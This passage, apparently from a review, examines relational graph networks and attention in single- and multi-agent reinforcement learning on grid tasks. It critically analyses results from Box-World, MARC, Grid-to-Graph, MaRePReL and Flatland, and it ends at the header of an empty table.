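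Filling an unseen entity's slot with zeros is not equivalent to masking it. In the attention example, an unmasked blank entity with score 0 and value 0 would take a fifth of the total weight and reduce the result from 1.5 to 1.2. Pooling needs a mask too, because although a blank vector leaves a sum unchanged, it lowers a mean of positive numbers and raises a maximum if all the real entries are negative.

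Each round of messages carries information across one edge. If an agent has an edge only to a teammate, and the teammate has one to a fruit, the fruit's features reach the teammate in the first round and the agent in the second. After m rounds, information has travelled at most m edges, unless the network also has a scene vector that every entity can read. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network with edges only between neighbouring cells needs N layers to carry information N cells.

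In MARC, any two entities in different cells have a direct edge, because one must be to the left of or above the other. Further R-GCN layers could combine relations, though they would not connect more entities. For example, whether two teammates stand next to the same fruit depends on three entities. After one layer, the fruit's vector can reflect the levels of the agents beside it, and after a second, a distant agent's vector can reflect this too. MARC uses only one R-GCN layer and does the remaining computation in pooling and dense layers, which is reasonable for a critic that produces a single estimate.

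Zambaldi and colleagues found a case where the number of attention blocks mattered even though every entity could attend to every other. In their puzzle, keys open boxes that hold further keys, and opening the wrong box starts a false trail that leads to a dead end. A single attention block was enough for top performance when the false trails were one box long, but trails of three boxes required more blocks.

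### Where the module sits

The same relational module can go in several parts of a multi-agent system, and its position determines whether agents use it when they act.

MARC has it only in the critic. The estimated value for agent i is

Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) = fᵢ(enc(oᵢ), a)

where oᵢ is the agent's observation and a lists the actions of all agents. The encoder enc builds the graph, applies the R-GCN and pools the result. All critics share it, while the dense network fᵢ belongs to agent i. The actors are plain dense networks. If the whole scene moves one cell, the output of enc stays the same, but an actor that reads absolute coordinates receives different numbers, and nothing in its design makes it choose the same action. It can at best learn to do so, because the critic scores the two scenes alike. Structure in the critic alone therefore shapes learning but leaves the acting policy flat. To run such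 an actor with a fifth agent, someone has to pad its input or leave spare slots.

Even MARC's critic is only partly relational, because the encoder accepts any number of entities in any order but fᵢ requires a fixed number of actions in a fixed order.

Structure in the critic alone can still help on the original task. Utke and colleagues added their encoder to the critic of MAPPO, a popular actor–critic algorithm, and changed nothing else. On a 7×7 pick-and-place task with two agents and one box, the agents learned faster and performed better at the end. Because the actor's architecture was unchanged, the improvement must have come from the critic's effect on training.

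Baker and colleagues put self-attention and pooling in the actor, so their agents can act with any number of visible boxes and opponents. During training, a separate value network receives the full, unmasked state. In a single-agent setting, Jiang and colleagues use one R-GCN to feed both the layers that choose actions and the layers that estimate values. A relational actor keeps its invariances after training, but it cannot respond to anything the representation leaves out, such as distance when the graph omits it.

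Value-mixing methods such as QMIX train a value function for each agent and combine the outputs into one team value with a mixing network. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds attention and shared entity encoders to QMIX so that the number of agents and objects can vary. Agents act without the mixer, each picking the action its own network values most highly. A relational mixer therefore has the same limitation as a relational critic unless the agents' own networks are also relational.

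Agents can also use the same equations to communicate. The nodes are then usually agents, and the edges show who can send messages to whom, so the graph need not describe any objects. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) compares twelve such methods. In two of them, DICG and GAAC, the graph network feeds only a critic, and the agents act without communicating. The other ten need working communication whenever the agents act, and some also need a central node that every agent can reach. If agents send updated vectors after each layer, information about a prey can travel beyond their communication range, but this requires more messages. If they exchange vectors only once, further layers only reprocess what they have already received.

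The module can also be a separate predictor. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) train a graph network with memory to predict what each agent will do, and append its output to the policy's observation.

### What it costs

Computation grows with the number of linked pairs. Eight entities form 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs and 16 form 240, so if every pair has an edge, doubling the number of entities roughly quadruples the work. Self-attention computes a score for every pair in every head. An R-GCN does less computation per edge than the general form because its messages do not depend on the receiver. It can multiply each entity's vector by each relation matrix once, and each edge then requires only an addition. A φᵉ that takes both entities as input must run separately for every edge.

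The choice of entities matters even more on a sparse grid. Under MARC's six relations, the foraging scene with four agents and four fruits has 116 labelled edges. Treating all 100 cells as entities would produce 20,484. Most of these are "left", "right", "top" and "bottom" edges, whose number grows with the square of the number of cells. Jiang and colleagues, who treat every cell as an entity, note that the number of edges between neighbouring cells grows only linearly.

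In a team, each agent may have to process its own graph, which multiplies the computation by the number of agents. A relational critic adds this computation only during training, while a relational actor requires it at every step, including after training.

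## How is a grid turned into a relational graph, and what did a single agent gain?

The multi-agent work on sparse grids draws on two earlier single-agent experiments. Zambaldi and colleagues (2018) used self-attention, so their agent learned which cells of a grid should exchange information. Jiang and colleagues (2021) instead wrote the relations as rules and used them to build a labelled graph. Both compared their agents with convolutional networks, which are a harder baseline than a network that reads a flat observation.

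### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed the game Box-World to require reasoning about relations. The agent moves around a 12×12 room with coloured pixels scattered at random. A single coloured pixel is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. Two adjacent pixels form a locked box. The right pixel is the lock, whose colour shows which key opens it, and the left pixel shows the contents, usually another key. One box holds a white gem, and only one sequence of boxes leads to it. Each key works once but may fit several locks, so the agent has to look ahead before using one. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 point for each correct box, but opening a wrong box loses 1 point and ends the level.

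In the attention agent, two small convolutional layers read the image. Each cell of the resulting feature map, with its x and y coordinates attached, counts as one entity. Attention blocks then pass information among all the cells, and max-pooling and dense layers turn the result into an action. The control agent replaces the attention blocks with three to six blocks of two 3×3 convolutions each and is otherwise the same. Since both agents receive the same cells and coordinates, the comparison tests the effect of attention across the whole room, not of object lists or relative positions. Each 3×3 layer carries information one cell further, so the deepest control, with twelve such layers, could link a key to a lock on the far side of the room, but only through many local steps.

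The training levels had one to four boxes on the path to the gem and up to four false trails. An agent moving at random solved 2.3% of the one-box levels and none of the four-box levels, so the agents earned their first rewards on the short levels. After training, the attention agent solved over 98% of levels and the control under 75%. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both, without further training, on levels with 6, 8 and 10 boxes on the path. The attention agent solved over 88% of levels at each length, while the control solved 5% of the six-box levels and none of the longer ones.

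Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer chain gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If every box carries the same risk of error and the training levels are spread evenly over the four lengths, an agent that solves 98% of the training levels should solve about 92% of ten-box levels. The attention agent therefore declined roughly as much as expected. An agent that solves 75% of the training levels should solve about half of the six-box levels. The control solved only 5%, so what it had learned must have depended on the chains being short.

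A second test used key–lock pairs that had never been part of a correct path in training, though they had appeared on false trails. The attention agent solved 97% of these levels and the control 13%. Opening a box on a false trail had always lost the agent a point and ended the level, so an agent could have learned to avoid these pairs. The control's low score may therefore reflect learned avoidance as well as a failure to learn how unlocking works in general.

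The attention weights suggest that the other agent had learned something more general. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. A key and its lock have the same colour values, so the network might only have matched similar numbers. Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours, and again found that keys and their locks attended to each other.

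Later versions of the game show that attention alone is not enough. *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) turned a simplified Box-World into an image-classification task, where a network had to distinguish chains that lead to the gem from broken ones. A relational network did best, but was not much better than random guessing. In *Relational-Grid-World* (2020), a simpler relational module called PrediNet was ahead of attention early in training, but attention overtook it.

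*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) varied both the input and the pooling method for self-attention agents on a 7×7 grid. Some agents received only the objects, at most eight vectors, and others received all 49 cells plus the key they were holding. Max-pooling was the best of four pooling methods with objects only, and the worst with all the cells. Brothers attributes its success with objects only to the gem being white, which has the highest possible value in every colour channel, so a maximum picks it out. The empty cells were light grey, numerically close to white, which probably made the drop worse. Zambaldi and colleagues also max-pooled over every cell and succeeded, but their agents needed at least 200 million steps, five times as many as Brothers used. On a mostly empty grid, which cells count as entities can therefore matter as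 much as how the network relates them.

### StarCraft II

Zambaldi and colleagues also trained agents on seven mini-games from the war game StarCraft II. A single agent commands all the units on its side, so these are not multi-agent experiments in the SMAC sense. The attention agent set new records in six of the mini-games and outscored a human grandmaster in four.

Little of this improvement came from attention. The convolutional control scored 187 to the attention agent's 196 at collecting minerals, and 295 to its 303 at defeating an enemy unit type called roaches. The control also beat the grandmaster in both games. The clearest difference was in a game against two other unit types, zerglings and banelings, where the attention agent scored 736 and the control 602. The best earlier learning agent had scored 125, so most of the gain over earlier work came from other changes, such as a better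 learning algorithm and longer training. The paper states that the attention agent equalled or beat the control in every game, but its table has the control ahead in one, by 5,055 to 4,906. Besides lacking attention, the control joined the features of all cells into one long vector for part of its output, whereas the attention agent max-pooled them.

In a test similar to changing the size of a team, agents trained to collect minerals with two marines had to play with 1, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Among medium-sized networks, the best run of the attention agent generalised better than the control. But results varied widely between runs, the advantage was smaller in larger networks, and Zambaldi and colleagues concluded that the question needed more work.

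Even this test did not change the number of entities given to the attention blocks, because the entities were the cells of a fixed 8×8 feature map. The longer chains in Box-World did not change it either, because they put more coloured pixels into a room of the same size. Attention can fail when the number does change. *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks* (2022) trained agents to push or lift one object in the presence of two others. Agents with attention got steadily worse as the number of objects moved away from three, even when there were fewer objects to distract them. Agents with relation networks, which apply a shared function to pairs of objects, still solved the tasks reliably.

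### From cells to edges

In Jiang and colleagues' method, Grid-to-Graph, the designer chooses the relations. Each cell becomes a node with features that record its contents, and an edge runs from cell a to cell b if a rule holds for that pair. An R-GCN then passes messages along the edges. In the rules below, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

| Group | Relations from a to b | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
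| Local | rightAdj, leftAdj | x_a = x_b ± 1 ∧ y_a = y_b |
| Local | topAdj, bottomAdj | x_a = x_b ∧ y_a = y_b ± 1 |
| Local | topRightAdj, topLeftAdj, bottomRightAdj, bottomLeftAdj | x_a = x_b ± 1 ∧ y_a = y_b ± 1 |
| Remote | right, left | x_a > x_b, x_a < x_b |
| Remote | top, bottom | y_a > y_b, y_a < y_b |
| Auxiliary | aligned | x_a = x_b ∨ y_a = y_b |
| Auxiliary | adjacent | abs(x_a − x_b) ≤ 1 ∧ abs(y_a − y_b) ≤ 1 |

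MARC, the multi-agent critic, uses the six remote and auxiliary relations.

The local rules alone reproduce a 3×3 convolution. Each of the eight cells around b satisfies exactly one local rule, different for each cell, so each sends its message through a different weight matrix. Together with the matrix for b itself, there are nine matrices, one for each position in a 3×3 window, and every cell on the grid uses the same nine. The R-GCN also averages the messages within each relation, but averaging has no effect when each relation has only one sender.

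With local rules alone, information about a goal in the top right corner of a 10×10 grid needs nine relational layers to reach an agent in the bottom left corner, but Jiang and colleagues used only two. With remote rules it needs one layer, because these rules link the agent directly to a goal above it and to its right.

This shortcut loses precision. For an agent in the leftmost column, the R-GCN averages over all 90 cells to its right. A goal among them contributes 1/90 of the average whether it is one column away or nine, so the first message encodes the goal's direction but not its distance. An agent in the fifth column has only 50 cells to its right, so the same goal contributes 1/50, and shifting the whole scene therefore changes the goal's contribution. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their network does well partly because it uses only relative positions, but with empty cells as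 nodes, some information about absolute position remains. MARC avoids this because its nodes are only the agents and objects.

### Lava, portals and monsters

Jiang and colleagues first compared their graph agent with a convolutional network on learning eight unchanged tasks. The graph agent did at least as well on all of them, and clearly better on Box-World and three of the five miniature Atari games. Because they had limited computing power, they shrank Box-World to a 10×10 room with two boxes on the path and one false trail. They did not test longer chains, so their result supports the earlier finding on learning but not on generalisation.

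The main zero-shot test is LavaCrossing, in which the agent must reach a goal by finding the gaps in rivers of lava. The difficulty level is the number of rivers. Jiang and colleagues trained on level 2 and tested on levels 1 and 3. They also tested a neural logic machine, a network modelled on logical rules. It received the same relations as input data, whereas in the R-GCN the relations determine which cells exchange messages. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

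| Agent | Level 2 (training) | Level 1 | Level 3 | Portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
| Neural logic machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| R-GCN | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

The agents performed equally well in training, so the difference on level 3 reflects generalisation, which makes this comparison cleaner than the one in Box-World. The neural logic machine achieved most of the R-GCN's gain, which suggests that access to the relations mattered more than how messages were passed. But the convolutional network also lacked the R-GCN's max-pooling. It joined the features of all cells into one vector, so its dense layers had separate weights for every place on the grid. We cannot tell from the table how much of the gap this caused.

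In the portal test, the rivers had no gaps, and the only way across was through a pair of portals. Jiang and colleagues redirected edges so that a message sent to one portal reached the other across the river. The convolutional network had no information about the portals and could only find one by chance. The two relational agents had this information but still lost 84% and 90% of their training return. Every agent did badly, although the paper describes this as zero-shot generalisation.

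One likely reason is that planning a route around obstacles takes many steps of message passing between cells. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) studied this on grids with blocked cells. To find the true distance to a goal, each cell had to exchange messages with its neighbours, as in a shortest-path algorithm. Less expressive relational networks could compute only the Manhattan distance (rows plus columns to the goal), which ignores blocked cells. The R-GCN has edges between neighbouring cells, but its two layers carry a message only two cells along a path, and its remote edges do not depend on where the lava is.

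In Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), the rules change in every episode. The agent must pick the one weapon that defeats the right monster, and a manual explains which weapon that is. An agent that ignores the manual wins less than half the time. Jiang and colleagues converted the manual into graph edges. In the simple version, an edge links each weapon directly to the monster it beats. In the harder version, the agent must combine several facts, such as a monster's team and element and the weapon properties that defeat that element.

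| Agent | Simple version, 6×6 (training) | Simple version, 10×10 | Harder version, 6×6 (training) | Harder version, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural logic machine | 93.0% | 99.4% | 21.0% | 19.6% |
| R-GCN | 93.0% | 98.2% | 86.3% | 96.6% |

Win rates mostly rose on the larger grid because it gives the agent more room to evade monsters. The R-GCN still worked there, but without an agent trained on the larger grid for comparison, we cannot tell how close it came to the best possible score. A model that read the manual as text won 55% on both grids, but it also had to learn to understand the text. The convolutional network could not use the manual. RTFM is therefore good evidence that a graph can combine spatial relations with other knowledge, but only weak evidence that graphs generalise better than convolutions.

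### Which relations did the work?

Jiang and colleagues removed groups of rules to see which mattered. Without the local rules, the agent did worse in almost all of the miniature Atari games. Adding the remote and auxiliary rules to the local ones improved performance in Seaquest, Asterix and Space Invaders and did not hurt it in the other two.

The graph network had mixed results against convolutional networks. With only local rules, it differed from the control in using max-pooling and in having more of its weights in the relational layers. It beat a convolutional network of similar total size in Seaquest and Breakout but lost to it in Space Invaders. Its advantage in Seaquest disappeared against the much larger convolutional network from the pooling comparison, so part of the apparent benefit of graphs came from how the graph and convolutional networks distributed their weights. All these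 ablations measured learning on unchanged games, and none shows which rules produced the zero-shot gain in LavaCrossing.

In his master's thesis, *Reinforcement learning with domain-specific relational inductive biases*, Vester (2021) built a grid game called Key-Corridors, in which keys open doors of the same colour. He trained agents on levels with one or two keys, then tested them on three keys and on a larger grid. An R-GCN whose edges imitated a 3×3 convolution performed about as well as a convolutional network, both in training and with a third key, so using a graph network made no difference by itself.

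Vester then added two relations specific to the game, "can pick up" and "can open". As a check, he gave another network random relations with the same number of edges. The table gives the average number of steps per episode over eight runs, where fewer is better. All four networks used max-pooling and had almost the same number of parameters.

| Network | Three keys, same grid | One or two keys, larger grid |
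|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 53.0 | 206.1 |
| R-GCN: convolution-like and random relations | 59.5 | 169.5 |
| R-GCN: convolution-like and game-specific relations | 21.4 | 91.6 |
| R-GCN: four directions and game-specific relations | 20.8 | 56.1 |

An average of 20.8 steps is close to the optimum. Pooling and size were the same, so neither explains the difference, and the failure of the random relations shows that extra edges help only if they are meaningful. The figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best average reached at any point in training, and performance on the larger grid worsened with further training.

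Unlike "left of", a "can open" edge also contains part of the solution, because it specifies which key fits which door. With one or two keys, an agent can ignore colours and head for whichever door has a key or the goal behind it, but this fails with three keys. When Vester changed the training levels so that agents needed colours from the start, the convolutional network took 24.6 steps with three keys and the R-GCN took 20.8. Much of the original gap therefore came from training levels that did not require the convolutional network to match keys to doors by colour.

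Vester also tried replacing the two hand-written relations with learned attention, as in Box-World, but this network did no better than the convolutional one. His agents trained for fewer than two million steps, about a hundredth of what the attention agents in Box-World needed, so they may have had too little experience to learn which keys open which doors.

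## What does a relational graph gain when several agents share a sparse grid?

The graph agents in the previous section acted alone, and every grid cell was a node. For teams, Utke and colleagues kept the relational network and six of its relations, but used only the agents and objects as nodes. Their method, MARC (Multi-Agent Relational Critic), uses this graph in the critics that guide training, while the policies remain ordinary dense networks.

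### Eight nodes instead of a hundred

In the foraging scene, MARC's 8 entity nodes form 56 ordered pairs. If each of the grid's 100 cells were a node, there would be 9,900 pairs, about 177 times as many. MARC trains on batches of 1,024 stored transitions, and each of the four agents needs its own value estimate for every transition, so one pass over a batch covers about 230,000 pairs with entity nodes and about 40 million with cell nodes.

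Using entities instead of cells as nodes reduces the number of pairs by an amount that depends on how empty the grid is. On a 15×15 grid with eight agents and one fruit, the entities form 72 ordered pairs and the cells form 50,400. On a 10×10 grid with 50 entities, the entities would form 2,450 ordered pairs, about a quarter of the cells' 9,900.

MARC's critics also take a smaller input than those in most centralised methods, because each critic receives only its own agent's observation. In these games every observation lists all the entities, so combining four observations would mostly repeat the same information.

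### Results on four grid tasks

Utke and colleagues designed one of the tasks themselves, Collaborative Pick and Place, in which two pickers collect three boxes on a 10×10 grid and hand them to two delivery agents, who drop them at goals. The first time a box changes hands, both agents earn 0.5, and passing it again brings a penalty of 1. Every step carries a penalty of 0.1, and a team that finishes within the 50-step limit gets a bonus of 1. The other tasks are 10×10 foraging with four agents and four fruits, 15×15 foraging with eight agents and one fruit, and Wolfpack with three predators and two prey.

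The experiments compared MARC with five other methods. MAAC uses the same learning algorithm as MARC, soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience and rewards policies for keeping some randomness. Its critics apply attention to the agents but have no separate nodes for objects. GA-AC adds a filter that removes agents it classifies as irrelevant. QMIX is the value-mixing method described earlier, and MAA2C and MAPPO are actor-critic methods without relational structure.

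MARC learned fastest and finished ahead on all four tasks. Its largest final leads were 69.9% in pick-and-place and 35.2% in 10×10 foraging. In 15×15 foraging it reached 99% of the maximum after 590,000 steps, while MAAC needed about 4.3 million, or 7.3 times as many. An earlier abstract, *Embracing Relational Reasoning in Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Utke, Houssineau and Montana, 2024), gives scores for three of the tasks. Each cell below shows the score after a million steps, followed by the final score.

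| Method | Foraging, 10×10 | Foraging, 15×15 | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARC | 0.25, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.98 | 270, 347 |
| MAPPO | 0.10, 0.53 | 0.01, 0.87 | 202, 221 |
| MAA2C | 0.04, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.86 | 174, 219 |
| QMIX | 0.00, 0.34 | 0.00, 0.00 | 4, 293 |
| MAAC | 0.02, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.96 | 177, 298 |

On the larger foraging grid, MAAC almost caught up with the relational graph, so the graph's advantage there is mostly learning speed. With four fruits, MAAC remained far behind. Agents with one fruit only have to gather around it, but agents with four must also agree on which to collect first and recognise which trees have none left. Attention among agents seems to be enough for the one-fruit task but not the four-fruit task, which fits Utke and colleagues' view that the graph should include the objects.

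The size of MARC's lead is less certain than its direction. The abstract reports 0.88 for MARC on 10×10 foraging, but the version published at AAAI in 2025 reports 81%. A relative lead of 35.2% on that figure puts MAPPO at about 60%, up from 0.53, so the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to about 21. The 69.9% gain on pick-and-place is hard to interpret because the rewards are negative. Four agents that do nothing for 50 steps collect a total of −20, and the plotted rewards lie between about −20 and 0. A percentage gain on such a scale depends on where zero is set. Adding 20 to every score would leave the ranking the same but change the percentage considerably.

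Each result averages only three training runs, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side. The very large differences, such as 0.98 against 0.03 after a million steps, are unlikely to be luck, but the percentages are not reliable to one decimal place.

MARC also differs from the baselines in more than its graph. MAPPO and MAA2C discard experience soon after using it, so they tend to need more environment steps, and they share one policy network among the agents, whereas MARC trains a separate one for each. MAAC is a closer match, but its critics take every agent's observation as input. The fairest comparison is the small pick-and-place experiment described earlier, in which MAPPO improved when it received MARC's encoder and nothing else changed. That result supports the encoder as a whole, but does not separate the effect of the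 spatial relations from that of the shared entity weights or the max-pooling.

None of MARC's five competitors uses a convolutional network to process the grid. In the single-agent experiments, convolutional networks were the harder baseline and sometimes matched or beat the graph. MARC's results show that a relational critic can beat critics that take flat observations, but not whether it would beat a convolutional one.

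### What the ablations changed

To find out which design choices mattered, Utke and colleagues reused the small pick-and-place task from their comparison of R-GCN and R-GAT, again with two training runs per version.

| Version | Performance relative to MARC |
|---|---|
| Only the eight local relations | 10.6% |
| Plain graph attention, no relation types | 23.4% |
| All cells as nodes | 46.9% after 8 million steps |
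| MARC's six relations plus the local ones | No improvement |

The local relations reproduce a 3×3 convolution when every cell is a node, and the paper describes them as representing a convolutional kernel. But this ablation kept only agents and objects as nodes. In the foraging scene used throughout, only two of the 28 pairs of entities are close enough for a local relation: agent 2 with the fruit at (5, 2), and agent 3 with the fruit at (7, 6). The other four entities would have no edges. Since MARC also removes coordinates, its critic would receive their levels but no information about their positions. A convolution avoids this problem because empty cells can relay information across the grid. The 10.6% result therefore shows that a graph of entities needs long-range edges. It is not evidence against convolutions, because testing those would require using local relations and cell nodes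 together.

When every cell is a node, the network has more information but learns more slowly. This may be partly because the R-GCN's averaging dilutes a single box among dozens of empty cells. With entity nodes, the same box might contribute a third or a half of a message. The 46.9% score also comes from a fixed point in training, so the cell version might have closed some of the gap with more time.

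The attention version lost the relation types but gained absolute coordinates as features, so it changed two things at once.

These figures are even less certain because they come from two runs, and a 95% interval from two runs extends about nine standard deviations to either side of the mean. Each step also subtracts 0.1 from the return, so returns in this game can be negative and "10.6% of the performance" has no fixed meaning. The ablations are better evidence that long-range edges between entities helped a lot on this task than they are for any ranking of the three weaker versions.

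### A near fruit and a far one

MARC's relations record the direction between two entities and whether they are adjacent, but no other information about distance. Suppose an agent stands at (5, 4) with two identical fruits in its row, each of which it can collect alone. In scene A the fruits are at (3, 4) and (9, 4), so the left one is nearer. In scene B they are at (1, 4) and (7, 4), so the right one is nearer. Both scenes produce the same graph, in which one fruit is to the agent's left, the other is to its right, all three entities are aligned and none are adjacent.

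In scene A, an agent can load the fruits at steps 2 and 7 if it goes left first, or at steps 4 and 9 if it goes right first. In scene B, these timings are swapped. MARC's critic has to give "step left" the same value in both scenes. It learns by minimising squared error, so if the scenes are equally common, "step left" and "step right" both get the average of the good value and the bad one. The actor receives the coordinates and could tell the scenes apart, but it learns only from the critic's estimates, which don't favour the nearer fruit.

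The mistake does little harm here because, with MARC's discount factor of 0.99, collecting both fruits two steps later lowers their value by 2%. On a small grid with a generous time limit, agents can still learn to reach fruits, wait for one another and load even if the critic ignores distance. How much harm it does also depends on the learning algorithm. MAPPO's updates use the rewards that agents collected as well as the critic's estimates, so some information about distance can still reach the actor when the critic is relational.

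Distance should matter more when agents have momentum. In Target, a task in a continuous plane, agents must reach their assigned landmarks without hitting each other or three moving obstacles. Utke and colleagues dropped the "aligned" relation for this task because exact alignment is not well defined in continuous space. They also added InforMARL, a graph method that includes distances and uses its graph in both the actor and the critic. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

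| Method | Structure | 3 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AC | Attention among agents, with a filter | 236.6 ± 3.5 | 530.6 ± 3.4 |
| MAAC | Attention among agents | 236.1 ± 2.9 | 527.9 ± 5.4 |
| MAA2C | None | 233.5 ± 2.1 | 68.8 ± 393.4 |
| MARC | Graph without distances | 212.7 ± 5.7 | 468.2 ± 4.2 |
| InforMARL | Graph with distances | 193.5 ± 4.3 | 426.1 ± 81.2 |
| MAPPO | None | 109.0 ± 16.2 | 304.7 ± 6.0 |
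| QMIX | Value mixing | 21.5 ± 14.8 | −90.0 ± 79.6 |

MARC trails MAAC by about 10% with three agents and 11% with seven, and its agents take one or two more steps to reach their targets. Utke and colleagues suspect that the graph is too coarse, since an agent that learns of an obstacle only when next to it may be moving too fast to avoid it, or may overshoot its landmark.

Two details complicate this explanation. InforMARL includes distances but still did worse than MARC with three agents, so including them does not guarantee a better result. With seven agents, the gap between the two is smaller than InforMARL's standard deviation. Utke and colleagues also tested replacing the four directions with eight narrower ones, which improved final performance, although the coarser version learned faster. The new relations describe angles more precisely but still do not encode distance. The test therefore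 confirms that the original graph left out useful information, but does not show that this information was distance.

### Three agents, five agents, six fruits

Utke and colleagues then changed the number of agents or fruits for the team trained on 10×10 foraging. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum. MAPPO's training score is the estimate derived above.

| Task | MARC | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
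| 4 agents, 4 fruits (MARC's training task) | 81% | about 60% |
| 3 agents, 4 fruits | 38% | 0% |
| 5 agents, 4 fruits | 93% | 88% |
| 4 agents, 6 fruits | 59% | 19% |

The scores partly reflect how hard each task is. According to the earlier abstract, this version of the game requires at least three agents to cooperate. If any three agents can cooperate, a team of five has ten possible groups of three, a team of four has four, and a team of three has only one. In a team of three, one agent in the wrong place stops all collection.

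MARC's result with six fruits is the most encouraging in the comparison. If all fruits are worth the same, its team collected slightly more fruit than it did with four, since 59% of six is 3.5 and 81% of four is 3.2. Its percentage fell because there was more to collect. On the same assumption, MAPPO's score corresponds to a drop from about 2.4 fruits to 1.1.

It is hard to say what produced this result. Utke and colleagues conclude that MARC "learns an invariance to the number of agents", but only the critic's encoder has that invariance. The policies tested on the changed tasks were dense networks with a fixed number of inputs.

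The paper does not explain how these networks processed longer or shorter observations. The experimenters could have padded the input, left spare slots or hidden some entities, and the choice can affect the score. If a slot is always empty in training, the network never learns useful weights for it, so filling it later adds an arbitrary signal. A fifth agent also needs a policy. MARC trains a separate one for each of its four agents, so the experimenters presumably had to copy one of them.

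It is also unclear how MAPPO was trained. The text describes training it "with the same varied number of fruits and agents", which could mean that MAPPO trained directly on each changed task. If so, MARC, with no further training, beat a method that had trained with six fruits, which would be a strong result. Alternatively, MAPPO may have trained on the original task and been tested on the changed ones afterwards, as MARC was. It would then have had the same problem with input length, and its 0% with three agents might reflect how the experimenters handled the empty slot. The phrase about training fits the first reading, but the text also calls the 0% a deterioration, which fits the second.

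The AAAI version and the longer preprint have the same wording and numbers. Both refer to a full table of generalisation results in the appendix, but the appendix has none. The numbers have no error bars, and the paper does not report how MARC would score if trained directly on the changed tasks. A replication would have to start from the paper's linked code for the method and the modified games. Until someone does one, the tests show that MARC's agents held up better than MAPPO's under some unspecified treatment of their inputs, but not that relational structure made the agents generalise.

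### Relations in the planner

A policy can avoid the problem of input length if another component selects the entities it needs to see. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with MaRePReL, a system that has no graph network. A planner that reasons about objects and relations splits the team's goal into subtasks, such as picking up a passenger, and assigns them to agents. Reinforcement learning then produces one policy for each type of subtask, which all agents share.

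An expert writes logical rules that specify which facts matter for each subtask. For a taxi that has to pick up passenger 1, the relevant facts are the positions of the taxis, the passenger's location and whether the passenger is already in a taxi. The system hides the other passengers. The pickup policy therefore receives an input of the same length whether two passengers are waiting or four, and the planner uses the policy more often when there are more passengers.

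Prabhakar and colleagues tested MaRePReL in three grid games: a taxi game and an office-errands game with two agents each, and a dungeon game with three. They ran five trials of 3 million steps. In the taxi game, MaRePReL learned to transport two, three and four passengers, while the performance of QMIX and three versions of deep Q-learning stayed near zero. The other methods did better on easy tasks. Q-learning agents with shared weights learned two of the three office tasks and the simplest dungeon.

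After learning to transport two passengers, the team needed less than half a million steps to learn to transport four, compared with 3 million steps to reach the same success rate from scratch. The agents kept learning on the new task, so this result measures faster adaptation, not zero-shot generalisation. The number of taxis stayed at two throughout. A third taxi would lengthen the pickup policy's input, which includes the position of every taxi.

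MaRePReL also adds more than relations. Its planner breaks a long task into short subtasks, and the algorithm gives agents a bonus for completing each one. The paper describes no such bonus for the competitors. The bonus alone could make a great difference in the office game, where the environment gives its main reward only after the team has finished everything. To test whether knowing the subtask is enough, Prabhakar and colleagues gave one competitor the plan as a text embedding compressed to four numbers. It failed on most tasks, but four numbers may not have preserved much of the plan, and the agent still had to pick out the relevant objects itself.

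The system applies to fewer problems than MARC. It needs a fully observable world and a central planner that keeps running while the agents act, and the planner's search grows exponentially with the number of agents and types of subtask. Its agents mostly work in parallel, so they could not play cooperative foraging, where several agents must arrive at a fruit and load it together, unless the planner could also make them wait.

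### Trains on a grid

Railways offer a natural test of relational graphs, because tracks already form a graph. Flatland is a grid-based simulator in which many trains must reach their stations without blocking one another. Relations such as "left of" and "adjacent to" would not capture which trains affect each other, because two trains in neighbouring cells may be on unconnected tracks, while two distant trains on the same single track may be heading for a deadlock.

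*Flatland-RL* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, offers a grid and a tree-shaped graph as input. The grid observation covers the whole map with five layers of features, or 4,500 numbers on a 30×30 map. The tree observation starts at the train and follows every permitted track to the next switch, where it branches again. Each node stores what lies along that stretch, including distances to other trains, whether they are moving in the same or the opposite direction, and the remaining distance to the target. Branches are ordered from left to right as seen from the train, so the tree stays the same if the whole map rotates. Unlike MARC's graph, the tree keeps distances, measured along the track.

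*Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that most of the reinforcement-learning entries used trees of this kind. This shows what competitors found practical, but they also changed rewards and algorithms, so the entries don't provide a controlled comparison of graph and grid.

*Improving the Efficiency and Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Deekshith and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner experiment, which compares three critics while giving all trains the same type of actor. The actor reads a tree observation taken from *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2022). The IPPO critic reads only the train's own observation, the MAPPO critic reads the observations of all trains, and the LCPPO critic passes messages between trains that are close together on the track network. These local groups usually have fewer than three members.

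With 10, 20 and 30 trains, the most trains arrived with the local critic, followed by the independent critic and then the global one. MAPPO learned nothing useful with the larger numbers of trains. Zhang and colleagues then tested policies trained with 20 trains, without training them further. The table gives the average share of trains that arrived, with standard deviations, over five training runs of 20 episodes each.

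| Critic used in training | Random breakdowns | Mixed speeds | Ten extra trains |
|---|---|---|---|
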